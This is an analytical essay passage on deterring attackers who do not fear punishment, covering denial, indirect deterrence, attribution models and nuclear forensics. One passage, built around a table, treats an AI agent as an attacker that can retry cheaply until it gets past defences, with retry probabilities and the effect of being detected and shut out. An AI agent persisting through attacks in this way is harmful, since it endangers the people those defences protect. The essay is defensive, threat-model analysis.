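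An AI system might one day help a person in despair who wants to kill strangers make something much deadlier than a gun. The threat of prison or death would deter such a person no better than it deters a suicidal shooter. But many mass shooters may not want destruction on that scale. About 70 per cent of mass shooters knew at least some of their victims, and most attackers at schools and workplaces belonged to the place they attacked. They were often angry at particular people or institutions, and a weapon that killed indiscriminately across a country would be poorly suited to attacking those targets.

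They may also lack the patience to make a complicated weapon. Nearly all of them were in a crisis in the days or weeks before the shooting, and such a weapon might take months or years to make. Some crises would pass in that time, and other people would have longer to notice. The Violence Project found evidence of significant planning in only 31 per cent of cases, though missing records probably make that figure too low. But the eight months of conversations before the Tumbler Ridge shooting show that at least some suicidal attackers can prepare for a long time.

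A wish for fame could make a lone attacker either less or more likely to use a disease as a weapon. An attacker who wants people to know his name may prefer a public shooting to a disease that spreads for weeks before anyone suspects a crime, and if he killed everyone, nobody would be left to know it. But some shooters have tried to kill more people than earlier attackers did, and a deadlier weapon would appeal to them.

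Lack of competence is the obstacle that AI is most likely to reduce. Kallenborn and Ackerman thought a lone individual would struggle to cause a catastrophe. The explosions in Las Vegas and Palm Springs suggest that access to a chatbot in 2025 did not make an attacker good at killing. More capable systems could supply more of the knowledge that attackers lack, but an attacker would still need materials and practical skill.

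The number of past shootings doesn't reliably show how many people would use an AI system's help to carry out an attack. The Violence Project counts an average of three to four mass shootings a year in the United States, while Bostrom's figure of one in a million would mean about 340 Americans whom no threat could deter. Some of those people may never act because they lack the means to carry out the attack they want. The Germanwings co-pilot already had the training and the aircraft when he decided to die, and an AI system that made up for missing expertise could put many more people in a similar position.

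## Denial and pressure on accomplices when punishment fails

A state that cannot frighten an attacker can still improve its defences or threaten the people who give the attacker money, shelter or weapons.

### How good the defences have to be

In the example from the first section, success is worth 100, the attempt costs 5, and the chance of success is 0.5. For an attacker who does not care about retaliation (C = 0), the attack is worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45. If better defences cut the chance of success to 0.04, the attack is worth 4 − 5 = −1, and the attacker refrains.

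But if the attacker loses nothing by trying (k = 0), the same attack is worth +4 and goes ahead. When C and V are both zero, the deterrence inequality reduces to sB > k, so the defender has to push s below k/B, which is 0.05 when k is 5. When k is zero, only a perfect defence would deter. Denial therefore deters only attackers who lose something by failing. It still defends against the rest, whose attacks go ahead but fail 96 per cent of the time.

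Attackers who are ready to die may still want to avoid failure. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a RAND study of al-Qaeda, argue that even hardened terrorists dislike operational risk. A foot soldier may be willing to die in a spectacular success but less willing to die in an attack that the police stop. His leaders know that their power depends on whether they seem to be winning.

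The attacker gives up k whatever happens but loses prestige only if the attack fails, so k does not quite capture the loss of prestige. Suppose the attacker would lose a further 20 from a public failure. The attack is then worth 100s − 20(1 − s) − 5, which is negative whenever s is below about 0.21. An organization that cares how it looks can therefore be deterred by much weaker defences than one that can fail in private.

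A group may also benefit from waiting, since it keeps its people and weapons for later. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, use the term "temporary deterrence" for cases where a group refrains from attacking while it prepares a larger strike. The lull gives the state time to find the group, but it can also make the state complacent.

### The Brooklyn Bridge plot

In early 2002 a senior al-Qaeda leader asked Iyman Faris, a truck driver from Ohio, to obtain equipment for destroying a bridge in New York. According to the Department of Justice's *Iyman Faris Sentenced for Providing Material Support to Al Qaeda* (2003), Faris admitted reporting in coded messages that he could not get the equipment, visiting the bridge in late 2002, and concluding that its security and structure made the plot unlikely to succeed. He also admitted sending a message in early 2003 that "the weather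 is too hot", code for the same conclusion.

The American government said a plot against the Brooklyn Bridge failed because the conspirators realised they could not carry it out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Guilty Plea in Terrorist Plot* (2003). The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who wrote the government's first strategy for deterring terrorist networks, counts calling off an attack for this reason as deterrence. In Manea's *Deterrence 2.0* (2011), an interview, he says that terrorists have called off innumerable attacks because they feared failure or a harsh response, but that governments have too often achieved this by accident.

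The bridge plot supports the idea that a low chance of success discourages attackers, but it is weaker evidence that guards do. Faris lacked the equipment he needed, and the bridge was strong for reasons unrelated to al-Qaeda, so he might have given up even if nobody had been guarding it. Fear of prison may also have contributed, because he was not planning to die and had a job and American citizenship to lose.

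The account of his reasons comes from his own admissions. The Los Angeles Times' *Suspect in Brooklyn Bridge Plot to Withdraw Plea* (2003) reported that he later tried to take back his guilty plea, but the judge refused and sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

### Displacement

An attacker who gives up on one target may choose another or switch methods, which researchers call displacement. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that after airports introduced metal detectors in the 1970s, hijackings fell and other kinds of attack rose. Some of the later attackers might otherwise have hijacked an aircraft, although the rise may have had other causes.

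Defences can also displace an attack to another country. Some analysts think al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were easier targets than American facilities in the Middle East. Trager and Zagorcheva think such displacement suggests that defences are useful. They argue that terrorists would be more motivated, and probably more active, if they could easily reach the targets they valued most.

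The point about al-Qaeda's incentives is fair, but the bombings killed more than 200 people, most of them Kenyans. An attack on a second-choice target can be just as deadly.

The same example shows how displacement can undo the gain from a defence. Suppose hijacking an aircraft is worth +45 to the attacker, and attacking a hotel offers a 0.6 chance of something worth 60. The hotel attack is worth 36 − 5 = +31, so the attacker prefers hijacking. If metal detectors reduce the value of hijacking to −1, the attacker chooses the hotel instead.

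The attacker is worse off by 14, but the public may not be better off. If a successful hijacking kills 20 people and a successful hotel attack kills 10, expected deaths fall from 10 to 6. If the hotel attack kills 30, expected deaths rise from 10 to 18, even though nobody hijacks an aircraft.

Displacement matters less when the attacker cares about a particular target, as a man with a grievance against his employer might. It also matters less when a defence blocks a step that many attacks share, such as crossing a border or buying a scarce material. Many attacks also need money, which is one reason to put pressure on the people who provide it.

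### Deterring the people an attacker needs

Indirect deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening people whose help the attacker needs. Davis and Jenkins describe al-Qaeda as a system that includes leaders, recruiters, financiers, suppliers, foot soldiers, religious figures and sympathetic populations. A committed leader may be impossible to deter, but a rich man who secretly funds the group has a lot to lose.

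Suppose a financier values the attack's success at only 20 and expects a 30 per cent chance that investigators will identify him. If the chance of success, the chance of retaliation and the loss are the same as in the base case, supporting the attack is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = −14 to him. He therefore refuses, even though investigators would probably not identify him.

Trager and Zagorcheva add that states should threaten people early in a plot, when success is still uncertain. In the base case, the chance of identification has to reach about 56 per cent to deter someone from an attack with an even chance of success. If the attack has only a 10 per cent chance of success, a chance of identification a little over 6 per cent is enough. But early preparations are often the hardest to detect.

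Pursuing helpers after an attack can harm a government's other interests. In 1985 the American government captured the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*, but Italy released the leader of the group responsible. Trager and Zagorcheva say the Americans were unwilling to accept the diplomatic harm of changing Italy's mind. They argue that a government should accept more harm to its other interests to punish such people if it wants to deter others, because the benefit extends beyond the one case.

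Helpers are also replaceable. If each possible financier has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, and a group can approach ten, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that deterring particular individuals weakens a group only when it has trouble replacing them, and that this is often true to only a limited degree. Indirect deterrence works best against people who can supply a rare skill or material, or when it frightens nearly everyone who could help.

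Leaders may also value things that a state can damage. Kroenig and Pavel (2012), in *How to Deter Terrorism*, respond to the common view that terrorists are irrational and will accept any consequence, including death. According to Keck's *Counterstrike*, a review of a book about American policy towards al-Qaeda, Kroenig and Pavel had earlier listed twelve things that the group's leaders and operatives valued. President Bush saw the list in 2005. It included personal glory, publicity, trust within a cell, the well-being of their families and support among Muslims. A state can damage some of these, such as glory and trust, without killing or capturing anyone.

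### How far to extend the threat

In a 2008 Hoover Institution article, Elbridge Colby proposed threatening retaliation against anyone whose support, complicity or gross negligence made a catastrophic attack possible. The retaliation could range from confiscating property to military action. He argued that identifying such people after an attack is easier than preventing one, because investigators know what happened and can take their time. He would not apply the policy to smaller attacks.

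Davis and Jenkins made a similar proposal for weapons of mass destruction. They wanted the United States to announce that it would punish any state or organization that even tolerated terrorists acquiring such weapons on its territory, and that it would lower its standard of evidence for guilt.

These threats might persuade a frightened or indifferent official to act, but they can weaken assurance, as house demolitions can. A villager near a hidden cell may not know about it, or may fear that its members will kill him if he talks. Colby insists that he is not proposing collective punishment, so the policy would depend on how fairly officials defined negligence.

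Threatening people who were not going to help can also provoke them. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, gives the Cuban missile crisis as an example of this error. He argues that Khrushchev wrongly believed the United States was going to try to overthrow Cuba's government, and sent the missiles to deter it.

Uri Fisher argues in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* that deterring the various parts of a terrorist organization would require policies that conflict with American values.

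### Threatening a group's cause

Many groups that cooperate with international terrorists care most about a local struggle. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a powerful state can threaten that struggle even if it cannot find the group's members or they do not fear death. For example, the state can aid the group's local enemies or restrict its fund-raising. A group that wants to keep the powerful state out of its conflict therefore has a reason to avoid more dangerous allies.

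Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for greater autonomy for Muslims in the southern Philippines. The Philippine army captured its main base in 2000, but the group fought on. According to intelligence officials, the group had let foreign militants train in its camps at the request of Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader. After the attacks of September 2001, the American and Philippine governments threatened to put the MILF on the US list of terrorist organizations, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad.

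In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian network. It later gave the army intelligence for operations against other militants. Trager and Zagorcheva chose this case partly because the MILF had worked with both networks before. Its apparent change of course is therefore better evidence of deterrence than restraint would be from a group that had never wanted such allies.

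They compare this with the use of force against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group that lived mainly by kidnapping for ransom. From January to July 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers fought the group on the island of Basilan. The troops killed several hundred members and rescued one of three hostages, but the other two died. Most of the group's leaders survived and moved its operations to the island of Jolo, where it launched more attacks.

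Two cases cannot show that threats work better than force, especially when the groups had such different aims. The clearest public threats against the MILF that Trager and Zagorcheva cite also date from 2003, after the group had promised to help with arrests. That year the American ambassador warned that the group's area would lose $30 million in aid unless it cut its ties to Jemaah Islamiah. The argument that threats produced the promise therefore relies on the operation against Abu Sayyaf as an implied warning and on private threats that may have come earlier.

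The MILF may not have kept its side of the bargain. Cohn (2007), in a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, wrote that it had been giving Abu Sayyaf support and sanctuary, which hindered American and Philippine operations. He still recommended strengthening the peace talks with the MILF as the best way to eliminate Abu Sayyaf. The two accounts could both be partly true if some MILF commanders cooperated with the army while others sheltered Abu Sayyaf.

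A state may also be able to limit how a group fights without stopping it from fighting. In 1996, after a destructive Israeli bombing campaign in Lebanon, Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva thought the agreement had generally worked. But in July 2006, a few months after their article appeared, Israel and Hezbollah went to war.

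Trager and Zagorcheva thought that only parts of al-Qaeda had aims so opposed to those of the United States that no bargain was possible. They expected denial to be useful even against those parts.

### Is this still deterrence?

One objection is that these writers use "deterrence" for almost any counterterrorism that works. Davis and Jenkins themselves thought deterrence "too limiting and too naive" a concept for the fight against al-Qaeda. They preferred the term "influence", which for them ranged from winning people over to crushing one group as a warning to the next. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, finds that newer models differ significantly from traditional deterrence theory. He asks writers to be more precise about whom they want to deter and from what.

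Under Trager and Zagorcheva's definition, a deterrence strategy must raise the costs an opponent expects, offer a better outcome if the opponent refrains, and rely on costs that the deterring state itself would impose in at least some circumstances. Persuading people that terrorism is wrong does not qualify, nor does the natural spread of a disease. Davis and Jenkins suggested that people in the Middle East would be less willing to support a biological attack on the United States if they understood that the disease would reach their own region. Such a warning could restrain someone whom nobody could trace, but the feared harm would come from the disease rather than from American retaliation.

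The definition still covers very different methods. Stopping the MILF from sheltering al-Qaeda was deterrence, but making it help with arrests was compellence in Schelling's sense, because the group had to do something new. If security stopped the bridge plot, that was denial. These differences matter because evidence that one method works is weak evidence that the others do. Examples of plotters who feared failure are a reason to protect targets, but they do not show that threatening to kill the plotters would have worked.

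### What is left to threaten

The table compares four attackers who would not be deterred by a threat to their own survival.

| Attacker | What a state can still threaten | Main weakness of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Organization with territory | Its land, money and political goals | It can wait or choose another target |
| Cell with a supplier | The supplier's property and freedom | It may find another supplier |
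| Lone person | Often very little, apart from the publicity the person hopes for | The person may choose an unprotected place |
| AI agent that can retry cheaply | Nothing obvious, unless the agent has goals that failure would set back | It can keep trying until it succeeds |

A lone person usually gets one attempt. Defences that cut the chance of success to 4 per cent will therefore prevent most such attacks, even if they deter nobody. The same defences are much less useful against an AI agent that loses almost nothing by trying again. If its attempts are independent, 17 of them give it an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50), and 100 give it a chance of about 98 per cent.

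Real attempts may not be independent. A defence that stops an agent once may stop it every time, or the agent may learn from each failure, as may the defender. If each failed attempt gives the defender a 20 per cent chance of finding the agent and permanently shutting it out, the agent's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 17 per cent, however long it is willing to continue. Detection helps even if the agent does not mind losing its access, because it cannot try again once it is shut out.

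A defender could also try to make the attacker lose something with each attempt. If success is worth 100 to the attacker and has a 4 per cent chance, a loss of more than 4 per attempt is enough to deter. The loss might be computing time, an account that took effort to obtain, or a secret method that stops working once the defender has seen it. An agent running on stolen computers might not care about losing computing time. The companies that build or run AI agents have money to lose, so making them liable would be a form of indirect deterrence, but only if someone could trace the attack to them.

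## Why deterrence needs attribution

Even a company or government with a lot to lose has little reason to fear punishment if nobody can trace an attack to it. In the base case, the attacker goes ahead if a, the chance of being identified, is below about 0.56. Attribution means finding out who carried out or ordered an attack, with enough confidence to act on it. It takes several steps, and a victim can fail at any of them.

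### From damage to culprit

1. The victim notices the attack, which may look like an accident or a technical fault.
2. Investigators trace the machine or material behind it.
3. They identify the person who used that machine or material.
4. They identify the sponsor, if somebody ordered or paid for the attack.
5. The victim persuades other people, such as allies, courts or its own public.

The distinction between machine, person and sponsor comes from Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. Lin argues that which one to look for depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A company that wants to block an intruder may only need to identify the machine, but a government that wants to punish a foreign ministry has to show that the ministry gave the order.

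If investigators had an 85 per cent chance of completing each of the first four steps after completing the one before, a would be only about 0.52 (0.85⁴), and the attacker in the base case would go ahead. Persuasion affects r, the chance of retaliation, because a government that convinces nobody may decide not to act. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* points out that states often base their accusations on intelligence they will not share, which leaves outsiders doubtful.

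Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution is a matter of degree and that uncertainty usually grows as the questions become more political. Technical evidence may settle how an intruder got in, but motives and sponsorship require more judgement. Investigators don't have to answer these questions in order, since a spy may name the sponsor before anyone has examined a computer. How much effort they make depends on the damage. A company may never investigate an intrusion that did no obvious harm, so an attacker who keeps the damage small also lowers the chance of being identified.

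Rid and Buchanan mention the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in June 1914. Police seized the gunman, Gavrilo Princip, on the spot, but his capture did not settle whether he was an agent of the Serbian state. An Austrian official who examined the evidence reported that it did not show that the Serbian government was complicit. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia two weeks later.

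### How sure a victim has to be

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives a rule for when a victim should retaliate. The more harm a mistaken punishment would do compared with the benefit of a correct one, the more certain the victim needs to be of the suspect's guilt. If punishing the guilty party is worth y to the victim, and the harm from punishing an innocent one by mistake is 1, retaliation is worthwhile only if the suspect's probability of guilt is greater than 1 − y. A victim with a y of 0.25 has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

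The table applies this reasoning to four responses. Apart from the criminal standard of proof, the entries are rough judgements.

| Response | What the victim must know | Certainty needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking access | The machine | Reasonable suspicion, since the victim can restore access | Minutes or hours, if the attack is continuing |
| Criminal conviction | The person | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Often years |
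| Sanctions | The sponsor | High, though the victim can lift them after a mistake | Weeks or months |
| War | The sponsor | Near certainty, since nobody can undo the deaths | Weeks or more, unless another attack is imminent |

Deterrence itself rarely requires speed. An attacker who expects investigators to find him in two years still has a reason not to attack. Pressure to act quickly usually comes from public anger or the wish to stop the next attack.

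A victim with several weapons tends to save the most destructive ones for cases where the evidence is clearest. Baliga and colleagues show that adding a less destructive weapon can weaken deterrence, because an unsure victim may use it where it would otherwise have used a more destructive one. In their model, adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence. They acknowledge that the model omits some objections to threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, such as the danger of making first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

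### Blaming the innocent

Wrongful blame can weaken deterrence as much as missed blame does, because it makes restraint less safe. In the base case, an actor's payoff is −27 from attacking and 0 from refraining. Suppose that an actor who refrains would be blamed for someone else's attack with probability f. If blame leads to an 80 per cent chance of retaliation that lowers its payoff by 100, refraining is worth −80f, so the actor attacks once f exceeds about 0.34.

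The actor would also reach the point of attacking if a fell by the same amount, from 0.9 to 0.56. The difference between its chance of being blamed if guilty and if innocent, a − f, is what deters it, and here that difference has to be at least 0.56. A government that blames the same enemy after every attack will never miss that enemy's attacks, but it gives the enemy no reason to refrain.

This calculation assumes that the victim punishes the actor at most once, so that attacking carries a 72 per cent chance of punishment in total. That is reasonable if the punishment is overthrowing a government. If punishments add up, as fines do, the actor runs the same risk of being punished for other people's attacks whether or not it attacks, so this risk does not affect its decision.

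The threat of punishment deters an actor only to the extent that attacking raises its risk of being punished. In the model that Baliga and colleagues use, punishments add up, so being blamed for another's attack does not directly change an actor's incentives. But false alarms, in which the victim perceives an attack that never happened, do weaken deterrence, because they can bring punishment on an actor who passed up the chance to attack.

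### Hiding behind a more aggressive suspect

The model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to strike, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a noisy signal, which represents all the defender's evidence, such as server locations and coding style. The signal may raise a false alarm, fail to reveal a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker.

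The defender combines this evidence with its beliefs about how often each suspect attacks. Suppose a clue is three times as likely to appear when B has attacked as when A has. If A and B attack equally often, the clue makes B 75 per cent likely to be guilty, and a defender who requires 70 per cent certainty will punish B. If A starts attacking three times as often as B, the same clue makes B only 50 per cent likely to be guilty, and the defender will not punish B. A's more frequent attacks therefore make it safer for B to attack.

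Baliga and colleagues prove that, in general, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less and some may attack more. This effect has a limit, because suspicion of each attacker depends on how active it is relative to the others. If every attacker became twice as active, each would be at least as suspect as before.

A government that concentrates on its worst enemies may therefore encourage others to attack, and those attacks make it harder to tell when the worst enemies are responsible. Baliga and colleagues make this criticism of the American cyber strategy of 2018, which focused on Russia and China. They recommend directing additional threats at the actors who are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because a slightly higher risk of punishment would change their minds.

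### When better attribution backfires

In the model, reducing false alarms never weakens deterrence and may strengthen it. The same is true of detecting more attacks, provided that the defender identifies the new ones correctly or that its accuracy in identifying attackers stays the same. But a defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it without being confident enough of the attacker's identity to punish them. Such a detection deters nobody, and it makes the defender less sure about similar attacks by others.

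Baliga and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical case in which Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi must be Saudi, so Iran punishes it. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes half.

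Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, a Saudi-looking attack would have only a 38 per cent chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of the additional Saudi attacks look Israeli, which cuts Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli from 76 to about 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well, and both countries attack whenever they can.

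Looking for certain proof can also make attacks more likely. In another example, the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. Finding the code in an attack proves North Korea's guilt, but its absence makes other evidence look weaker, so the United States retaliates less often when it does not find the code. Because the code turns up in only a quarter of attacks, North Korea's probability of attacking rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

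These examples prove that better evidence can do harm, but not how often it does. They also depend on attackers knowing what the defender can detect. An improvement in detection can neither embolden nor deter attackers until they learn of it.

A defender can do better by committing to a retaliation rule before any attack. In another example, a defender without such a rule retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is weak or strong. The best rule, which leads to fewer attacks, is to ignore weak evidence and retaliate three-quarters of the time after strong evidence. A government that promises to retaliate more often after every kind of evidence would punish more innocent parties, especially once its threats had deterred many real attacks.

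### Attackers who identify themselves

Some attackers make attribution easier by claiming responsibility. A group that wants foreign troops to leave has a reason to claim its attacks, because a government cannot meet the demands of an unknown attacker. *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (2016) treats anonymous attacks as a puzzle for this reason. A group that wants only destruction has no demands to make, so it lacks this reason to claim an attack. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, denied that it had carried out the Tokyo subway attack.

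Most terrorist attacks go unclaimed. According to Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026), terrorists claimed roughly 60 per cent of attacks in the 1970s, fewer than 15 per cent in the 1990s, and between 8 and 13 per cent a year from 2018 to 2022. The share rose in 2023 and 2024, largely because Hamas and groups with Iranian backing claimed many attacks during the conflict that began on 7 October 2023. The National Interest's *Why Terrorists Do—and Don't—Take Credit for Attacks* quotes the political scientist Eric Min, who found open claims for only about 4,000 of 30,000 attacks in an earlier database.

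Political demands explain only part of this pattern. Two groups fighting for the independence of Balochistan, a region mostly in Pakistan, claimed 86 and 95 per cent of their attacks. But between 2021 and 2024, ethnonationalist groups as a whole claimed only 20 per cent of theirs, compared with 30 per cent for jihadists and 77 per cent for anarchists, whose goals are usually much less specific than a new border. Competition also matters, because a group may claim an attack to stop its rivals from taking credit.

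Fear of retaliation is one reason attackers don't claim responsibility, so a threat meant to deter attacks may also make them harder to attribute. However, Small Wars Journal reports that very light and very heavy repression both encourage groups to claim attacks, while moderate repression discourages them from doing so. State sponsors also press the groups they support to keep quiet, so that the state can deny its involvement.

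Groups sometimes falsely claim responsibility for attacks to look stronger, so a claim doesn't prove who carried out an attack. Even a true claim doesn't mean that punishment would have deterred the group. The group may have claimed the attack because it expected no serious response, or because it wanted one.

### Framing someone else to start a war

An attacker can also escape blame by making someone else look guilty. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are most tempted to imitate actors who are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against such actors is especially convincing. American officials say that Russian hackers disguised an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics as North Korean. Such tricks also help real culprits, since a state known for hacking can plausibly claim that someone framed it.

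Sometimes an attacker frames a state because it wants the victim to retaliate against that state. In the deterrence inequality, that retaliation adds to B, the value of success, and does the real attacker little or no harm. During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst, which starts a reaction without being changed by it. For a group that wanted to destroy civilization, such a war would make up for its own lack of weapons.

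Nobody has started a nuclear war this way, and many strategists thought the idea unworkable. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that AI and digital deception are making it more plausible. He expects leaders in a crisis to assume the worst about their rival and to check the evidence less carefully. In 1998, for example, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, American investigators at first blamed Iraq for computer intrusions that three teenagers had carried out.

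Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, also by Johnson, describes a false news report from 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that his country had them too. Israel said the report was false, and no war followed. The case shows that a senior official can respond to a fabrication before checking it, but it is weak evidence that a government would launch missiles because of one.

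A second-strike capability gives some protection against this kind of deception, and against false alarms, because a government that can retaliate later can wait for better evidence. Communication between rivals also helps, but a denial over a hotline proves little, since a guilty government would deny the attack too.

### The limit of attribution

Perfect attribution deters only attackers who would lose more from retaliation than they gain from attacking. In the base case, even if identification and retaliation were both certain, the attacker would still go ahead if it valued success at more than 210 (0.5 × 210 − 100 − 5 = 0). When C is zero, as it is for Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, better attribution adds no deterrence. Identifying such an attacker may still help the police stop a second attack or find accomplices who do have something to lose.

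## Tracing a nuclear or biological attack to its source

The threat of retaliation could deter a government from giving terrorists a nuclear bomb if it thought investigators would trace the bomb back to it, because it would have a country to lose. Unlike a missile, a smuggled bomb has no trajectory to follow, so it lacks what Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, calls a clear return address. A return address is an identifiable person, group or state that has something to lose and to which a victim can trace an attack.

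President Bush warned in his West Point speech that dictators could secretly provide weapons of mass destruction to terrorist allies. *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that quotes him, argues that a little technological innovation could make deterrence useful against this threat. The argument rests on the fact that states own all the known nuclear weapons and most of the material that could fuel one. Even terrorists who do not fear retaliation would therefore probably depend, knowingly or not, on a supplier that can be deterred by it.

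### What nuclear forensics can reveal

Nuclear forensics is the analysis of nuclear material, or of the debris and signals from an explosion, to find out where the material came from and what has happened to it. *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 report that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and the American Physical Society produced together, describes how it works.

A nuclear explosion turns the bomb into very hot plasma, which condenses on dust. Some of the dust falls to the ground downwind and the rest drifts away in a cloud. The crater is too radioactive to approach at first, so teams collect fallout on the ground and aircraft sample the cloud. They need only about a billionth of the debris, but it has to come from several places because some elements condense sooner than others, and the proportions in a single sample can be misleading.

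Intercepted material is easier to study because it keeps its original physical and chemical form. Portable instruments can show whether it is a hospital's radiation source, reactor waste or something usable in a weapon. A laboratory can then measure how far uranium has been enriched and which impurities it contains, both of which depend on where it was mined and how it was processed. Plutonium carries traces that show what kind of reactor made it and how long it spent there. The vehicle and packaging may hold hairs, fibres or soil that help the police.

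Radioactive decay also gives the material's age, the time since it was last chemically purified. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. If purification removed all the americium, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 after t years is roughly 2^(t/14.3) − 1, ignoring the much slower decay of the americium. A ratio of 0.27 means the plutonium is about five years old. A government that had stopped producing plutonium ten years earlier would be a less likely source, unless it had repurified old stock.

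The 2008 report estimates how long investigators would need after an explosion:

| Question | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Was it a nuclear explosion? | An hour or less |
| Was the fuel uranium or plutonium? | Hours to days |
| How old was the material, and how was it produced? | A week to months |
| What was the design of the bomb? | Weeks to months |

Deterrence can still work despite these delays, but the report warns that political pressure to name a culprit quickly could lead to a mistaken or opportunistic accusation. It recommends that an expert panel review the evidence before a president announces who was responsible.

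### Matching the material to a place

Laboratory measurements describe the material, but investigators need something to compare it with before they can name its source. According to the 2008 report, more than 40 countries had enough highly enriched uranium for at least one weapon, so learning that a bomb used uranium would leave many suspects. Further measurements would reduce that number. The American Physical Society and AAAS caution that differences between materials are not as specific as fingerprints, though in most cases they allow investigators to rule broad classes of sources in or out.

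The best way to trace material is to compare it with a physical sample from each possible source, because a laboratory can test the sample again for an impurity that nobody thought to record. The existing archives are incomplete, and governments have reasons to keep theirs secret. One is that a state that hands over samples makes it easier for others to trace an attack to it. Levi regards these gaps as a fundamental limit and advises against any strategy that assumes near-perfect attribution.

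The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), a review ordered by Congress, found that American capabilities had improved since 2010 but that most areas were still short of resources. Funding fell in 2017 and 2018 as the government shifted its attention from nuclear terrorism to competition with powers such as Russia and China. Yet the government's 2018 strategy, quoted in The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*, said that deterring states from supporting nuclear terrorists requires quick and accurate attribution. A presidential memorandum reorganized the programme in January 2021, and the review called it a good start.

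The reviewers also doubted that the agencies were ready to work together. Several people told them that the barriers to sharing secret information would fall in a crisis, but the reviewers thought it a mistake to rely on this without practising such sharing beforehand. They believed that a visible forensics programme contributes to deterrence, though the National Academies acknowledge that the contribution is hard to measure because nobody knows which attacks it prevented. The Academies add that police work and intelligence may matter as much as laboratory work, or more.

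### Given, sold or stolen

Even a perfect match shows only where the material was made. A president may have ordered the transfer, a guard may have sold the material, or thieves may have taken it. The material's age shows when it was purified but not when it left the facility, so it may have gone missing under an earlier government.

Nuclear material sometimes goes missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed 1,080 cases of trafficking and other unauthorized activity between 1993 and 2006, and about a quarter involved nuclear material rather than other radioactive substances. In 2011 Moldovan authorities caught a lawyer trying to sell highly enriched uranium. Forensic analysis found that it very likely came from Russia, according to Global Security Review. That finding is not evidence that the Russian government wanted him to have it.

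Levi thinks it extraordinarily unlikely that the United States could be certain whether a state's leaders had authorized a transfer. The timing would help a little, since a transfer during a crisis is more likely to be deliberate than one in quiet times. But if a government threatened to punish only deliberate transfers, any supplier could still claim that its leaders had not authorized the transfer.

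### The case that states would be caught

In *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), the political scientists Lieber and Press summarise their argument that states will not give nuclear weapons to terrorists. They approach attribution by first identifying the terrorists and then asking who sponsors them. Investigators might then find the supplier even if the debris yielded little evidence.

*States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, an International Security brief of a journal article by Lieber and Press, reports that investigators traced 73 per cent of past high-casualty terrorist attacks to the group responsible. The figure was 97 per cent for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Lieber and Press think linking the group to a state sponsor is easy, because few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have more than one sponsor,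 and, by their count in 2013, only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. They conclude that giving a bomb to terrorists would be as suicidal for a state as using it directly.

They also doubt that a victim would insist on proof. In a passage quoted by The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, they ask whether "lingering doubts about sponsorship" would hold Israel back if Hezbollah attacked it and Israel suspected that Iran had supplied the weapons.

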